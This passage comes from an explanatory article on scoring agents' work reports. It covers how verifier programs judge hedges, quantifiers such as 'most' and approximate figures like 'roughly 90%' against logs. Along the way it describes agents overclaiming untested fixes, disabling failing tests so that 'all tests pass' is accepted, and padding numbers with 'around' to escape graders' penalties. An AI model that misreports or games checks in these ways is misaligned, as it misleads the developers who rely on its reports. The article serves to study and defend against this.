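# Scoring hedged, quantified and approximate statements in AI agents' reports

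## The statements to be scored and the record they are scored against

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. It reads the results and decides what to do next. A coding agent may spend an hour on a repair that a developer described in two sentences. When it stops, it writes an agent report, which describes what it did and the result. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, define a report as the agent's complete account of its work at a particular point in a conversation, and a claim as a checkable statement within it. Developers who delegate work seldom follow the individual steps, so the report is often all they read before they accept the result. An agent that resumes the job later may have little other information about the earlier work.

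The work record is the log of commands, tool outputs and file changes, together with the state of the system the agent worked on. A matcher is a program, usually a language model with instructions, that compares a statement in the report with the work record and returns a verdict. Developers can use the verdicts to evaluate a finished agent or as a reward in training.

Flat claims, which carry no hedge at all, give a matcher the least trouble. "I created four files" is true or false, and a directory listing settles it. Much of what agents write is softer than that. Take this invented report:

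> Most tests pass, coverage is roughly 90%, the login fix should now work, and I believe the migration completed.

| Statement | What the work record contains |
|---|---|
| Most tests pass | 412 tests: 371 passed, 29 failed, 12 skipped |
| Coverage is roughly 90% | Line coverage, the share of code lines that the tests execute, of 87.4% |
| The login fix should now work | The agent edited the login code and did not run it again. The login does work when someone tries it later. |
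| I believe the migration completed | The command that moves the database tables exited with code 0, the usual signal for success. The agent looked at nothing else. 45 of the 48 tables moved. |

In the last two rows, what the agent had seen differed from what was true. The agent had seen an exit code of 0, but three tables were missing from the database, which one query would have shown. With the login, the decisive evidence did not yet exist when the agent wrote. Yang and colleagues faced the same question of timing in their own data, and they gave their matcher only the records from before the report. In a case from their collection that closely resembles the login statement, an agent rebuilt a plugin, ran a standalone test against a mock client in 19 milliseconds, and reported that the plugin "should start normally". The test had not touched the real services, and the user's next attempt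 hung. Yang and colleagues classed the claim as unfaithful, though they granted that "should" preserved some uncertainty.

### From a verdict to a reward

Yang and colleagues built the matcher FaithDetector on the model GPT-6 Astra. It takes a complete report and the log that preceded it, picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the log, and labels it "faithful" or "unfaithful", giving the evidence and its reasons. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. FaithDetector caught 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked unfaithful, and the annotators' labels agreed with 91% of its "unfaithful" labels.

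One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned a report that an installation command had generated a file. The file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded. The annotators accepted the file as a normal side effect of the command, but FaithDetector required a later check of the file itself. The migration had a worse outcome and raises the same question of how far an exit code of 0 supports the word "completed".

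A matcher may also need more than two verdicts. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of question answering, uses four: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. Only "supported" counts in a claim's favour. The login statement might have been classed as unverifiable when the agent wrote its report.

Reinforcement learning turns such verdicts into changes in the model. The model makes several attempts at the same task, each attempt receives a number, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the better attempts become more probable. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this for long answers to factual questions. Their program splits an answer into T claims, checks each against web search results, and counts the F claims that the evidence supports. The central term of the reward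 is

F / (T + 1),

where the added 1 prevents division by zero. Two further terms reward detail and relevance, because models trained on precision alone learn to write short answers with little in them. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the average reward of the group from the reward of each answer. The difference, called the advantage, decides which way the model moves.

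Without the two extra terms, the formula gives the example report 3/5, or 0.6, if the matcher accepts three of its four statements, and 0.8 if it accepts all four. Suppose the other three reports in its group earn 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. With three statements accepted, the report's score equals the group average of 0.6, so its advantage is zero. With all four accepted, the average rises to 0.65 and the advantage to 0.15. One lenient verdict on "roughly 90%" is therefore enough to make training push the model towards this way of writing, which it otherwise would not do.

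Other formulas give a single verdict more weight. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares a reward equal to the share of supported claims with an all-or-nothing reward, which an answer loses if a verifier finds any contradiction between it and the evidence. An answer with one contradiction therefore gets the same all-or-nothing reward as an answer with four.

These formulas come from question answering. In agent training, by contrast, a whole run often gets one reward at the end. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this can reinforce a false statement in a successful run along with everything else in it. Some rewards ignore the report. In *Anchor* (2026), a test bed built on business software, a program runs a series of checks on the system's final state, and each check returns pass, fail or "not applicable".

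Yang and colleagues want separate scores for the task and the report. They propose a test that keeps the work record fixed and compares three versions of the report: overstated, faithful and over-hedged. All three should get the same task score but different reporting scores. An overclaim is a statement that says more than the work record supports, such as "all tests pass" in the example. Over-hedging is doubt or vagueness about something the record settles, such as "some tests may pass" when the agent can see the count of 371. A reporting score that penalises only false claims would miss over-hedging, and Yang and colleagues warn that it would favour omission.

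### Loosening the content and lowering the commitment

"Roughly" and "I believe" soften a statement in different ways, and linguists have had trouble distinguishing them from the start. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, objected to the convention among logicians that a meaningful sentence is simply true or false. He borrowed the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. He suggested that a man of 5 feet 7 inches might be tall to degree 0.3, and a man of 5 feet 11 inches to degree 0.8. A sentence calling either man tall is true to the same degree, and two sentences joined by "and" take the lower of their two values. In a passage that Vlasyan quotes, he defined hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy".

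That definition works well for "roughly". One of Lakoff's examples is the sentence that approximately half of the prime numbers have the form 4N + 1. He would not call it false, hesitated to call it absolutely true, and gave it a high degree of truth. A number theorist can still be entirely sure of it, because "approximately" widens the claim without reducing the speaker's confidence.

Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) named the second function in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, a study of how doctors in a large pediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another. They divided hedges into approximators and shields. Approximators change the content of a statement. An adaptor such as "sort of" stretches a term to a case that fits it badly, and a rounder such as "about" makes a figure inexact. Shields change only the speaker's relation to the content. *Training LLMs to Recognize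 Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of the two kinds of shield. "I think his feet were blue" has a plausibility shield, which signals weak commitment. "According to her estimates" is an attribution shield, which assigns responsibility for the claim to someone else. An agent that writes "the migration tool reported success" also uses an attribution shield.

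For scoring, it is useful to reserve the word "hedge" for shields, which are phrases that lower the writer's commitment to a claim. An approximator is a phrase that makes the content of the claim less precise, and a quantifier ("all", "most", "several") is a word for how many or what share.

Deleting the phrase usually shows which kind it is. The fourth statement of the example still makes the same claim about the same database if "I believe" is removed. Removing "roughly" from the second makes its claim narrower, and false given the figure of 87.4%.

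Much of the literature, including current work, calls both kinds hedges. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, counts "approximately" and "roughly" as uncertainty markers, along with "I believe" and "probably". Paige and colleagues list rounders as one type of hedge and expressions of doubt as another. Grouping the two does little harm when the aim is to count hedging words, but it would do a good deal of harm in a matcher. If the matcher treats "roughly" as doubt, it might excuse a report of "roughly 90%" when coverage is 60%, because the agent was never sure. If it treats "I believe" as approximation, it has to invent a margin of error for the word "completed".

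### Taking a statement apart

A matcher that respects the distinction extracts up to four things from a statement. The commitment is how strongly the writer asserts the statement. The core claim is the statement without its hedge. The core claim may contain a quantity, and the quantity may have a tolerance, which is how far the true value can be from the stated one before the matcher scores the statement as false.

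| Statement | Commitment | Core claim | Quantity | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tests pass | full | most tests pass | "most" | whatever range "most" covers |
| Coverage is roughly 90% | full | coverage is roughly 90% | 90% | some margin, from "roughly" |
| The login fix should now work | lowered by "should" | the login fix now works | none | none |
| I believe the migration completed | lowered by "I believe" | the migration completed | none in words, though "completed" suggests 48 of 48 | none stated |

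A statement can also contain several soft phrases, which the matcher has to process from the outside in. In "I think roughly 90% should pass", it first removes "I think", which governs the whole sentence, and records it as lowered commitment. It then removes "should" and records it as a prediction. The remaining core claim, "roughly 90% pass", has a figure of 90% and a tolerance that "roughly" leaves unspecified.

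Scoring then works in the reverse order. The matcher computes the real share (371 of 412, or 90.0%) and checks whether the stated figure is within the tolerance. This gives a verdict on the core claim, and the matcher considers the hedges only after that. Letting "I think" widen the range to, say, 80–100% is a mistake, because the phrase expresses the writer's doubt about the claim, not the range the claim covers. Even in this order, it can be unclear whether "I think" and "should" express two separate doubts or the same doubt twice, namely that the agent has not run the tests.

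In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) made this kind of separation by hand on 4,987 Hebrew sentences from the Israeli parliament. They use "factuality" to mean how a speaker presents a claim, whether as fact or as possibility, and their annotators did not judge whether the claims were true. One layer of the scheme records the speaker's confidence (high, mid or low), another lists the hedging words, and a third records whether a quantifier is universal, existential or partial, and whether a number is accurate, an estimate or obscure. "Roughly 90%" would be marked as an estimate in the quantity layer whatever the speaker's confidence.

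The separation is slightly incomplete, since the scheme's list of hedges includes "approximately" and "many". The preceding step, identifying the claims in each sentence, is also unreliable. Three annotators worked through the same 100 sentences and all agreed on the claims in only 65. That uncertainty carries over to any reward that divides by the number of claims.

### Finding the hedge

A matcher has to find a hedge before it can remove it, and the obvious way is to use a list of words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) still uses such a list, which contains "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably", "seem", "appear" and a few more. The program matches whole words, so it does not count "may" again inside "maybe", and it drops a match if any of the three preceding words is a negation. The list is designed for precision in short explanations of moral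 judgments and may work well there. It would miss every hedge in the example report, because neither "should" nor "believe" is on it.

Adding the missing words produces false matches. "The login fix should now work" is a prediction, but "the endpoint should return an error for unknown users" is a requirement and "you should restart the server" is advice, and neither of those expresses doubt. Even the stacked example, "roughly 90% should pass", could state a required pass rate in a discussion of release criteria. "Appear" is also ambiguous, since a button can appear to work or appear on the settings page. Paige and colleagues note that "I think" is often a hedge but may not be one in reply to "So what do you think?".

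An early common benchmark for the problem was the shared task of the 2010 Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL), in which 23 teams took part by CoNLL's count. The organisers, Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), described what they called uncertainty cues in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*. In biology papers, a cue could be an auxiliary ("may", "should"), a verb ("suggest", "suspect"), an adjective or adverb ("likely"), or the conjunction "or". In Wikipedia articles, the cues were "weasel" words, such as "many" and "most", which give an impression of substance but are vague. The organisers warned that a listed word is not always a cue, since its context may justify it.

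Sentences with at least one cue counted as uncertain, and the rest as factual. The example report is a single sentence, so this rule makes all of it uncertain, including the coverage figure. A second part of the task, which used only the biology papers, is more useful to a matcher because it involved finding each cue's scope, the stretch of text that the cue governs. Annotators marked the shortest cue and the widest scope they could, so that text outside the scope could usually still be treated as fact. In the example, "should" governs the clause about the login, and "I believe" governs the clause about the migration. The statements about the tests and the coverage are outside both scopes.

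Even with these rules, annotators could still confuse looseness with doubt. In *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012), two annotators applied the rules to articles about genetically modified crops. They could not agree on a sentence saying that cassava production had increased "more than threefold", because one thought "more than" made it uncertain. A detector trained on the CoNLL data was also unreliable on these articles.

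Hedge detection has since improved, but unevenly. The usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found). On the CoNLL Wikipedia sentences, the 2010 winner scored 60.2 out of 100, and *You Should Probably Read This* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) reached 70.24 with a small neural network. Paige and colleagues tested models on spoken retellings of a Road Runner cartoon. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.908 out of 1 after they trained it further on those retellings. GPT-4o, a far larger general model, scored 0.712 with three worked examples in its prompt and 0.536 without them. Its main fault was over-detection. Even with the examples, more than a third of the words it listed were not hedges according to the human coding.

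GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors may well do better. The advantage of training on the right kind of text is harder to dismiss, and *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) still describes detecting hedge cues as "highly domain-dependent". Instead of using a list of hedges, some researchers ask a language model to extract them from each sentence, as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) does. None of these benchmarks consists of agent reports, where requirements, advice and predictions appear together and "should" can introduce any of them.

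Even if the matcher finds every hedge and splits every statement correctly, it still needs rules for scoring the parts, and the candidate rules conflict. Does "most" mean anything over half, and do the 12 skipped tests belong in the total? Is 87.4% close enough to "roughly 90%", and who sets the margin? The migration left three tables behind, but the agent said only that it believed the migration had completed, and it is disputed whether such a sentence asserts anything that could be false. One could read "I believe" as a probability and apply a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's real probability gives the best expected score, but the agent never stated a number. One could also read it as a remark about how much the agent had checked, but then it is unclear whether the score should depend on the login having turned out to work. Whichever rule a developer picks, it is also an open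 question what an agent will write after a few thousand rounds of training on it.

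## "Most tests pass": when a quantified statement is true

Linguists have a standard definition of "most", and it sets a low bar. Barwise and Cooper (1981) gave it within generalized quantifier theory, in which a quantifier stands for a relation between two sets. As Hackl (2009), in *On the grammar and processing of proportional quantifiers*, presents it, "most A are B" is true when

|A ∩ B| > |A − B|,

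that is, when more of the As are Bs than are not. In the example report, 371 tests passed and 41 did not, so "most tests pass" is true. It would still be true with only 215 passes out of 412 (52.2%), because the other 197 are fewer.

Hackl tested whether people treat "most" and "more than half" alike. Twenty students heard a sentence such as "Most of the dots are blue" and uncovered 10 to 12 dots on a screen, two or three at a time. A single dot decided the answer, so with 11 dots the sentence was true if 6 were blue and false if 5 were. The students were highly accurate with both phrases, and neither their accuracy nor their overall speed differed significantly between phrases. They therefore accepted "most" when 54.5% of the dots were blue, not far above the 52.2% in the variation.

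A matcher has to distinguish "the most" from "most". If 12 of the 29 failures are in the login module and no other module has more than 9, "login has the most failures" is true but "most failures are in login" is false. Hackl points out that the German phrase "die meisten" can have either meaning.

### A higher or blurred boundary

Writers seldom use "most" for narrow majorities. In *On measurement and quantification*, Solt (2016) found that "most" is very rare in written texts for shares of 50–55%, becomes steadily more common above that, and peaks at 80–85%, according to the summary in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?* (Denić and Szymanik, 2022). For example, "most Americans are female" is an odd way to report a share of 50.7%, while "more than half" is fine. *Quantification in ordinary language* (2011) describes the implicit boundary for "most" as "much larger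 than half" but doesn't give a figure.

"Most tests pass" is false at 52.2% if the higher boundary is part of what "most" means, and true but misleading if the boundary is only a habit of usage. Solt takes the second position. She argues that people judge "most" by roughly comparing two amounts, so they typically use it when one amount is plainly larger, and readers come to expect a clear majority.

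Denić and Szymanik tested this with negated sentences, where inferences of that kind usually disappear. "John ate a cookie or an apple" suggests that he did not eat both, but "John didn't eat a cookie or an apple" is false if he ate both. If the higher boundary were only an inference, "most" and "more than half" should have the same boundary in negated sentences. Participants read a statement such as "55% of the birlers are enciad" and judged whether a second sentence about the birlers was true. Each participant saw only one of the two phrases, in either plain or negated sentences. The analysis covered 165 people in the first experiment and 235 in the second. Because of the percentages used, a boundary of exactly 50% would show up as 49%.

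| Average boundary | "More than half" | "Most" |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, plain | 48.4% | 51.7% |
| Experiment 1, negated | 47.3% | 51.0% |
| Experiment 2, plain | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Experiment 2, negated | 48.6% | 54.8% |

The difference persisted under negation, and Denić and Szymanik conclude that it is part of the meaning of "most". However, one of two statistical tests in the second experiment found that negation did affect the difference. Denić and Szymanik propose that "most" means "more than a share r", where r is at least one half and context determines its exact value.

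For a matcher, the size of the difference matters more than its cause. The average boundaries are 51.7% and 55.9%, far below the 80–85% at which writers use "most" most frequently. A rule that made "most" false at 65% would mistake the shares writers usually describe with the word for the only shares at which readers accept it.

The averages also hide differences between people. In *Uncovering the Structure of Semantic Representations Using a Computational Model of Decision-Making*, Ramotowska, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to each person's answers and response times in a similar task. Fixing the boundary at 50% for "more than half" and "fewer than half" gave the better model for 57 of 72 people. When they also fixed it at 50% for "most", the number fell to 41. In a second experiment, people's boundaries stayed stable over two weeks. Some of the variation in how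 people judge "most" therefore comes from readers having different but fairly steady boundaries, so no single cut-off will suit them all.

Both studies used invented words such as "birlers" so that prior expectations would not affect the results. Developers have expectations about test suites, and many would object to "most tests pass" when only 60% pass. Because r depends on context, it can account for this, but neither study measured what value developers would give it.

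### What the reader infers

A reader who sees "most tests pass" will usually conclude that some do not. The standard explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is that speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires. An agent that knew all the tests had passed would have written "all", so "most" suggests "not all". This inference is correct for the example report, but if all 412 tests had passed, it would have led the developer to look for failures that did not exist.

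Linguists disagree about how firmly "most" excludes "all". Hackl treats "not all" as a presupposition that speakers can cancel, as in "most of them, in fact all of them". Ariel (2023), in slides for a pragmatics workshop, argues against "more than half" as the basic meaning of "most". She expects such a short word to express a simple concept, and points out that the two expressions differ in how they exclude "all". If the exclusion is part of the meaning, "most tests pass" is false when all 412 pass. Otherwise it is true but misleading, and a matcher that checks only for truth will accept it.

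Grice's maxim also applies to the ordinary case, in which 371 tests pass. The agent had the exact count but reported "most", which covers any count from 207 up. The harm depends on what the developer wants to know. Someone deciding whether to release the software needs to know that 29 tests failed, and "most" would still be true if 150 had.

Where tests fail can matter more than how many fail. Suppose the user asked for a repair to the login module, and all 29 failures are in that module. With 371 of 412 tests passing, "most tests pass" is still true, but the user will probably take it as good news about the repair.

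| What happened | "More than half" | Higher or blurred boundary | Grice's maxim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 371 of 412 pass | true | true | omits a known count |
| 215 of 412 pass | true | false or borderline | misleading |
| 371 of 412 pass, all 29 failures in login | true | true | misleading |
| 412 of 412 pass | true | true, unless "most" means "not all" | misleading |

Only the maxim catches the login case, which is probably the one that would annoy the user most. A matcher needs the user's request as well as the test log to detect it.

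### Which tests count

The definition of "most" leaves open whether A includes skipped tests, which did not run, perhaps because they need a service that was unavailable. The pass rate is 90.0% (371 of 412) with the 12 skipped tests and 92.8% (371 of 400) without them. "Most" is true either way, but when the pass rate is close to half, the choice can determine whether it is true. With 205 passes, 195 failures and 12 skips, more than half of the tests that ran passed, but only 49.8% of all tests did.

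The login variation raises the same question. If the login module has 40 tests and 29 fail, only 11 pass (27.5%). "Most tests pass" is then false for the tests the user asked about, though true for the whole suite. In the annotation scheme by Goldin and colleagues, annotators record the whole that each percentage or fraction refers to, if they know it. A matcher could do the same for quantifiers, and mark a statement as ambiguous when two plausible wholes give different verdicts.

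"All" depends on the total even more. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the quantifiers whose truth does not vary with context, unlike "many" and "few", but that holds only once the set is fixed. If 400 tests pass, none fails and 12 do not run, "all tests pass" is true of the tests that ran but false of the suite. Developers often say it in this situation without meaning to mislead, which is a case for leniency. But an agent can skip a failing test by adding one line to the code, and a matcher that ignores skips would then accept "all tests pass". A sensible compromise is to compare the skips with those in place before the task began, keep tests the agent disabled in the total, and require at most a mention of older skips.

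If the agent mistypes a folder name and the test program finds no tests, "all tests pass" is true in generalized quantifier theory. The theory defines "every A is B" as A being a subset of B, and the empty set is a subset of every set. "Most tests pass" is false here, because zero is not greater than zero. A matcher should reject the "all" statement too, since readers would not take it to mean that nothing ran.

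### "Several" and "a few"

"Several tests fail" and "a few tests fail" are much harder for a matcher to check, because neither has an agreed upper limit and it is unclear whether they refer to a number or a share. Twenty-nine failures, for example, are a lot to fix by hand but only 7.0% of the suite. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* defines "many" and "few" by comparing the count with a number n supplied by the context, so someone still has to choose n.

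Some researchers define a quantifier by a fixed percentage. *VAQUUM* (2025), a study of vague quantifiers in models that process images and text, mentions earlier work in which "few" applies to less than 17% of the objects. By that rule, "few tests fail" would be true with up to 70 failures in 412 tests, and many developers would disagree. People also disagree about where the boundaries lie. In the model by Ramotowska and colleagues, the boundaries for "many" and "few" varied more between participants than the boundary for "most", and much more than the one for "more than half".

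"Few" and "a few" also direct attention differently. According to the psycholinguistic work that *VAQUUM* cites, "a few people were at the party" is about those who came, while "few people were at the party" is about those who stayed away. Similarly, "a few tests fail" and "few tests fail" could both be true of the same 29 failures, but the first draws the reader's attention to the failures and the second reassures the reader.

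A matcher can still catch clear errors. "Several tests fail" is false if none or only one fails, and it is seriously misleading if 300 do. Between those extremes, a true-or-false verdict would mostly reflect how the matcher interprets "several". It is better to accept the word and ask separately whether the agent should have given the number.

### From a word to a score

The simplest rule is a hard threshold, where the statement earns 1 if the share is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. At 50%, every case in the table above earns 1. The rule is easy to check and explain, but the whole reward can depend on one test, and a developer who raises the threshold to exclude narrow majorities has to justify the new figure.

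A graded membership function replaces the step with a curve, in the spirit of Lakoff's degrees of truth. Denić and Szymanik fitted this one to their participants' answers:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((T − x)/k))

Here x is the percentage in the statement, T is the person's boundary, and k controls how gradual the change is. They used the curve to estimate the probability that a person would answer "true", and a matcher could use that probability as a score. With k = 4, their starting value for the fits, and T = 55.9, a pass rate of 90.0% scores almost exactly 1 and 52.2% scores 0.28. With T = 51.7, the first experiment's average, the score for 52.2% rises to 0.53. The curve avoids a sudden jump in score at the boundary, but scores for close cases still depend heavily on which experiment's average the developer uses.

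Another approach is to estimate how likely a cooperative speaker would be to choose "most" for the actual count. It comes from the Rational Speech Act model, a Bayesian model of how speakers and listeners communicate. Ramotowska and colleagues describe the model as useful for explaining speakers' word choices. In a simple version, the listener takes a phrase literally and guesses one of the counts it allows, treating them all as equally likely. The speaker chooses each true phrase with a probability proportional to the listener's chance of guessing the actual count from it.

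Suppose a speaker can use "some", "about half", "most" or "all" to report how many of 412 tests passed. "Some" is true for 412 possible counts, "most" for 206, and "all" for one. If "about half" covers 45–55%, it is true for 41. When 371 tests pass, only "some" and "most" are true. A listener who guesses at random among the counts that fit the word has a 1/412 chance of guessing 371 after hearing "some" and a 1/206 chance after hearing "most". A speaker who chooses between the words in proportion to those chances says "most" with probability 2/3.

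| Passing tests | Threshold at 50% | Curve, T = 51.7 | Curve, T = 55.9 | Cooperative speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 of 412 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 215 of 412 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 412 of 412 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

Only the speaker model gives "most" a lower score when all the tests pass, because "all" would have been much more informative. It also gives 215 of 412 a lower score, but only because "about half" is on the list. Without that phrase, 215 would score 0.67 as well. If the speaker can also state the exact count without a penalty, the probability of "most" falls below 0.01 in every row. This is a numerical version of Grice's complaint about the missing count. To keep "most" acceptable, the developer has to penalise the extra length of a number, and the size of that penalty then largely determines the score.

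When the matcher uses the whole suite as the total, all of these rules give the login variation the same score as the original report.

The matcher can also misread quantifiers. *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of 'Most'* (2019) trained two small networks on a task from *The Meaning of 'Most'* (Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues, 2009), in which 12 adults saw yellow and blue dots for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to count them, and said whether most were yellow. In most arrangements of the dots, the adults made more mistakes as the two numbers drew closer. The networks were also sensitive to the ratio. This would be a defect in a matcher, because the test log contains exact numbers and 205 against 207 should be as easy to judge as any other result.

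Those networks are old and far simpler than current models, but the recent evidence is mixed. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* cites several studies that found problems with quantifiers in text and image tasks, and others that found models using them much as people do. *VAQUUM* adds that most tests of models on images have used sharp quantifiers, such as "none", "all" and "more than half", so they provide less evidence about vague ones such as "several". It is safer to have the language model extract the quantifier, the total and the counts, and to leave the comparison to ordinary code. A developer who prefers the model's judgment can at least test it as Denić and Szymanik tested people, by keeping the sentence fixed, varying the percentage and seeing where the verdict changes.

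### The count beside the word

One objection is that agents would have to fill their reports with numbers. A long task can produce dozens of counts, and few developers want to read them all. Grice's maxim supports this objection, because it also rules out giving more information than the purpose requires.

The agent can, however, give the count beside the word: "Most tests pass (371 of 412; 29 fail, 12 skipped)." A reader in a hurry can skip the bracket. The matcher can check the figures exactly, so the disputed boundary of "most" has little effect on the score. If the agent rounds the figures, the matcher needs a tolerance, but that is a narrower problem than deciding what "most" means. The agent needs to give a count only where the record contains one and the reader might act on it. For example, readers don't need to know how many files "several" refers to in "I read several files to understand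 the layout".

In the login variation, even the full count would mislead the user. The agent should write "371 of 412 tests pass, but all 29 failures are in the login module", which is hardly longer than the version with the bracket.

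## "Roughly 90% coverage": how close is close enough

The coverage tool measured 87.4%, so "coverage is roughly 90%" is 2.6 percentage points too high. The word "roughly" doesn't specify how much error is acceptable. Fact-checking programs, question-answering benchmarks and auditors all have rules for how much error to allow, and the verdict on this statement depends on which rule is applied.

People would read "90%" loosely even without "roughly". Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, discussed the sentence "France is hexagonal", which is true enough in some conversations and not in others. The participants set the standard of precision as they talk, and he observed that raising it is easier than lowering it. A developer who asks whether coverage has reached 88% has raised the standard, so "90%" is a bad answer if the tool printed 87.4%.

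Lasersohn's *Pragmatic Halos* (1999) is stricter about truth. If Mary arrived a few seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false on his account, but so close to the truth that nobody would normally object. An expression's "halo" is his term for the values that are close enough, and words such as "exactly" shrink it. A matcher that returns only "true" or "false" cannot mark a statement as false but close enough.

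In *Approximate interpretation of number words*, Krifka (2007) asked why people interpret round numbers in particular as approximate. A speaker can say that Vienna is 1,000 kilometres from Amsterdam when the distance is 965, but "965 kilometres" leaves little room for error. Speakers have a reason to use round numbers because they are short, and listeners also consider what is probable. Ten whole percentages, from 85 to 94, round to 90 to the nearest ten, so a listener who knows that people round should expect one of those values, not necessarily 90. Adding "roughly" rules out the exact reading but doesn't specify how wide the range is.

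### Rounding to the stated figure

One solution is to infer the tolerance from how the number is rounded. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, a program that checks articles summarising a database. It translates a claim such as "four previous lifetime bans" into a query, runs it, and accepts the claim if the result, rounded to any number of significant digits, matches the number in the text. If coverage is 87.4%, "87%" and "90%" would therefore both be correct, while "85%" would be wrong even though it is closer to the true value than "90%" is.

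Nobody has to choose a margin under this rule, but it is far too lenient with some numbers. For example, 371 rounds to 400 at one significant digit, so "About 400 of the 412 tests pass" would be correct if 371 passed, although it suggests that about 12 tests did not pass rather than 41. Coverage of 95.1% rounds to 100% in the same way, but few developers would accept calling that "100% coverage". The leniency makes more sense in AggChecker because, like a spell checker, it marks suspicious passages for a person to look at. Even with this rule, Jo and colleagues found errors in about a third of 53 published articles.

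A stricter version holds a figure to the precision that its digits suggest. That works for "87%" but not for "90%", because the final zero could mean several things:

| "90%" rounded to the nearest | Range it covers | Verdict for 87.4% |
|---|---|---|
| ten | 85–95% | true |
| five | 87.5–92.5% | false, by 0.1 points |
| one | 89.5–90.5% | false |

"Roughly" makes the last reading unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the agent rounded to the nearest ten or the nearest five. The rest of the report might help with that. An agent that also writes "roughly 85%" and "roughly 75%" is probably rounding to the nearest five.

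*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a checker for papers written by AI research agents. It searches the result files for each number in a paper, at the precision the paper gives, and skips numbers with only one significant digit because they match too many unrelated values. In the example report, the test pass rate is 90.0%, so a matcher that searches the work record for anything close to 90% would find the pass rate and accept the statement about coverage. The checker in *Beyond fabrication* certifies a number only if the surrounding text in the file also indicates that it is the right quantity. It then repeats the scoring with decoy claims that differ from the real ones only in value, to see how often a match would arise by chance.

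### A fixed margin of error

Thorne and Vlachos (2017), in *An Extensible Framework for Verification of Numerical Claims*, used a limit on the relative error:

|stated value − true value| / true value

Their program accepts a claim if the error is below a threshold that the user sets. One of their examples is "Around 80 million people were inhabitants of Germany in 2015". The database gives 81,413,145, so the error is 1.7% and the verdict is "true". *Scrutinizer* (2020), a later system for checking long documents against data, also lets the user set the permitted error.

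For "roughly 90%", the relative error is 2.6/87.4, or 3.0%. The statement passes with a limit of 5% and fails with a limit of 2%, and nothing about coverage makes either limit the natural choice.

With percentages, relative error also depends on which share the agent reports. Suppose the agent had written "roughly 10% of the lines are untested". The true figure is 12.6%, so the error is 2.6/12.6, or 20.6%, and the statement fails both limits. It contains the same information as "roughly 90% coverage", so an agent could improve its score by always reporting the larger share. Measuring the error in percentage points avoids this, because the error is 2.6 points either way.

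Different quantities may also need different margins, as the history of SimpleQA, a widely used benchmark, illustrates. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper, presents the benchmark's 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer. A language model grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if the contradiction is hedged. The original instructions required numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure.

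Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that this instruction worked badly. The grader marked 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle as incorrect because the reference answer was 2,111,578. When they ran the grader ten times on each response, it also graded some answers inconsistently, including approximately correct numbers such as 180 stars per hour where the reference was 200.

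Their revision states an acceptable range in each numerical reference answer. As a rule, counts up to 50 must match exactly, quantities from 51 to 10,000 may be off by about 1% in either direction, and larger ones by about 5%. These ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4.

A margin of 1% around 87.4% runs from 86.5% to 88.3%, which excludes 90%. The 29 failed tests and the three missing tables would need exact figures, which seems about right for agent reports because their counts usually come straight from a log. A developer could write a similar list of margins for each kind of quantity before training starts.

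The same grading prompt's treatment of "around" is less suitable. In one example, the reference answer is 120k, with a range from 118k to 122k. "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. *Cortex* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which counts answers "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted.

Wei and colleagues suggest a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for one not attempted and −p for an incorrect one. With p = 9, adding "around" to "100k" would raise its score from −9 to 0. "Around 120k" would presumably still score 1, because the instructions accept any answer in the range. An agent would then have a reason to put "around" before every number. This may do little harm in a benchmark, but in a training reward it would let an agent write "roughly 60%" for coverage of 87.4% without penalty.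 A matcher should give approximate figures a somewhat wider margin, but still mark them false when they fall outside it.

### When a small error changes a decision

Accountants have long argued about whether a percentage limit is enough to decide if an error matters. They call an error in a company's accounts material if it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on them. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a company that has overstated its net income by 4%. The company's managers and auditor call this immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%.

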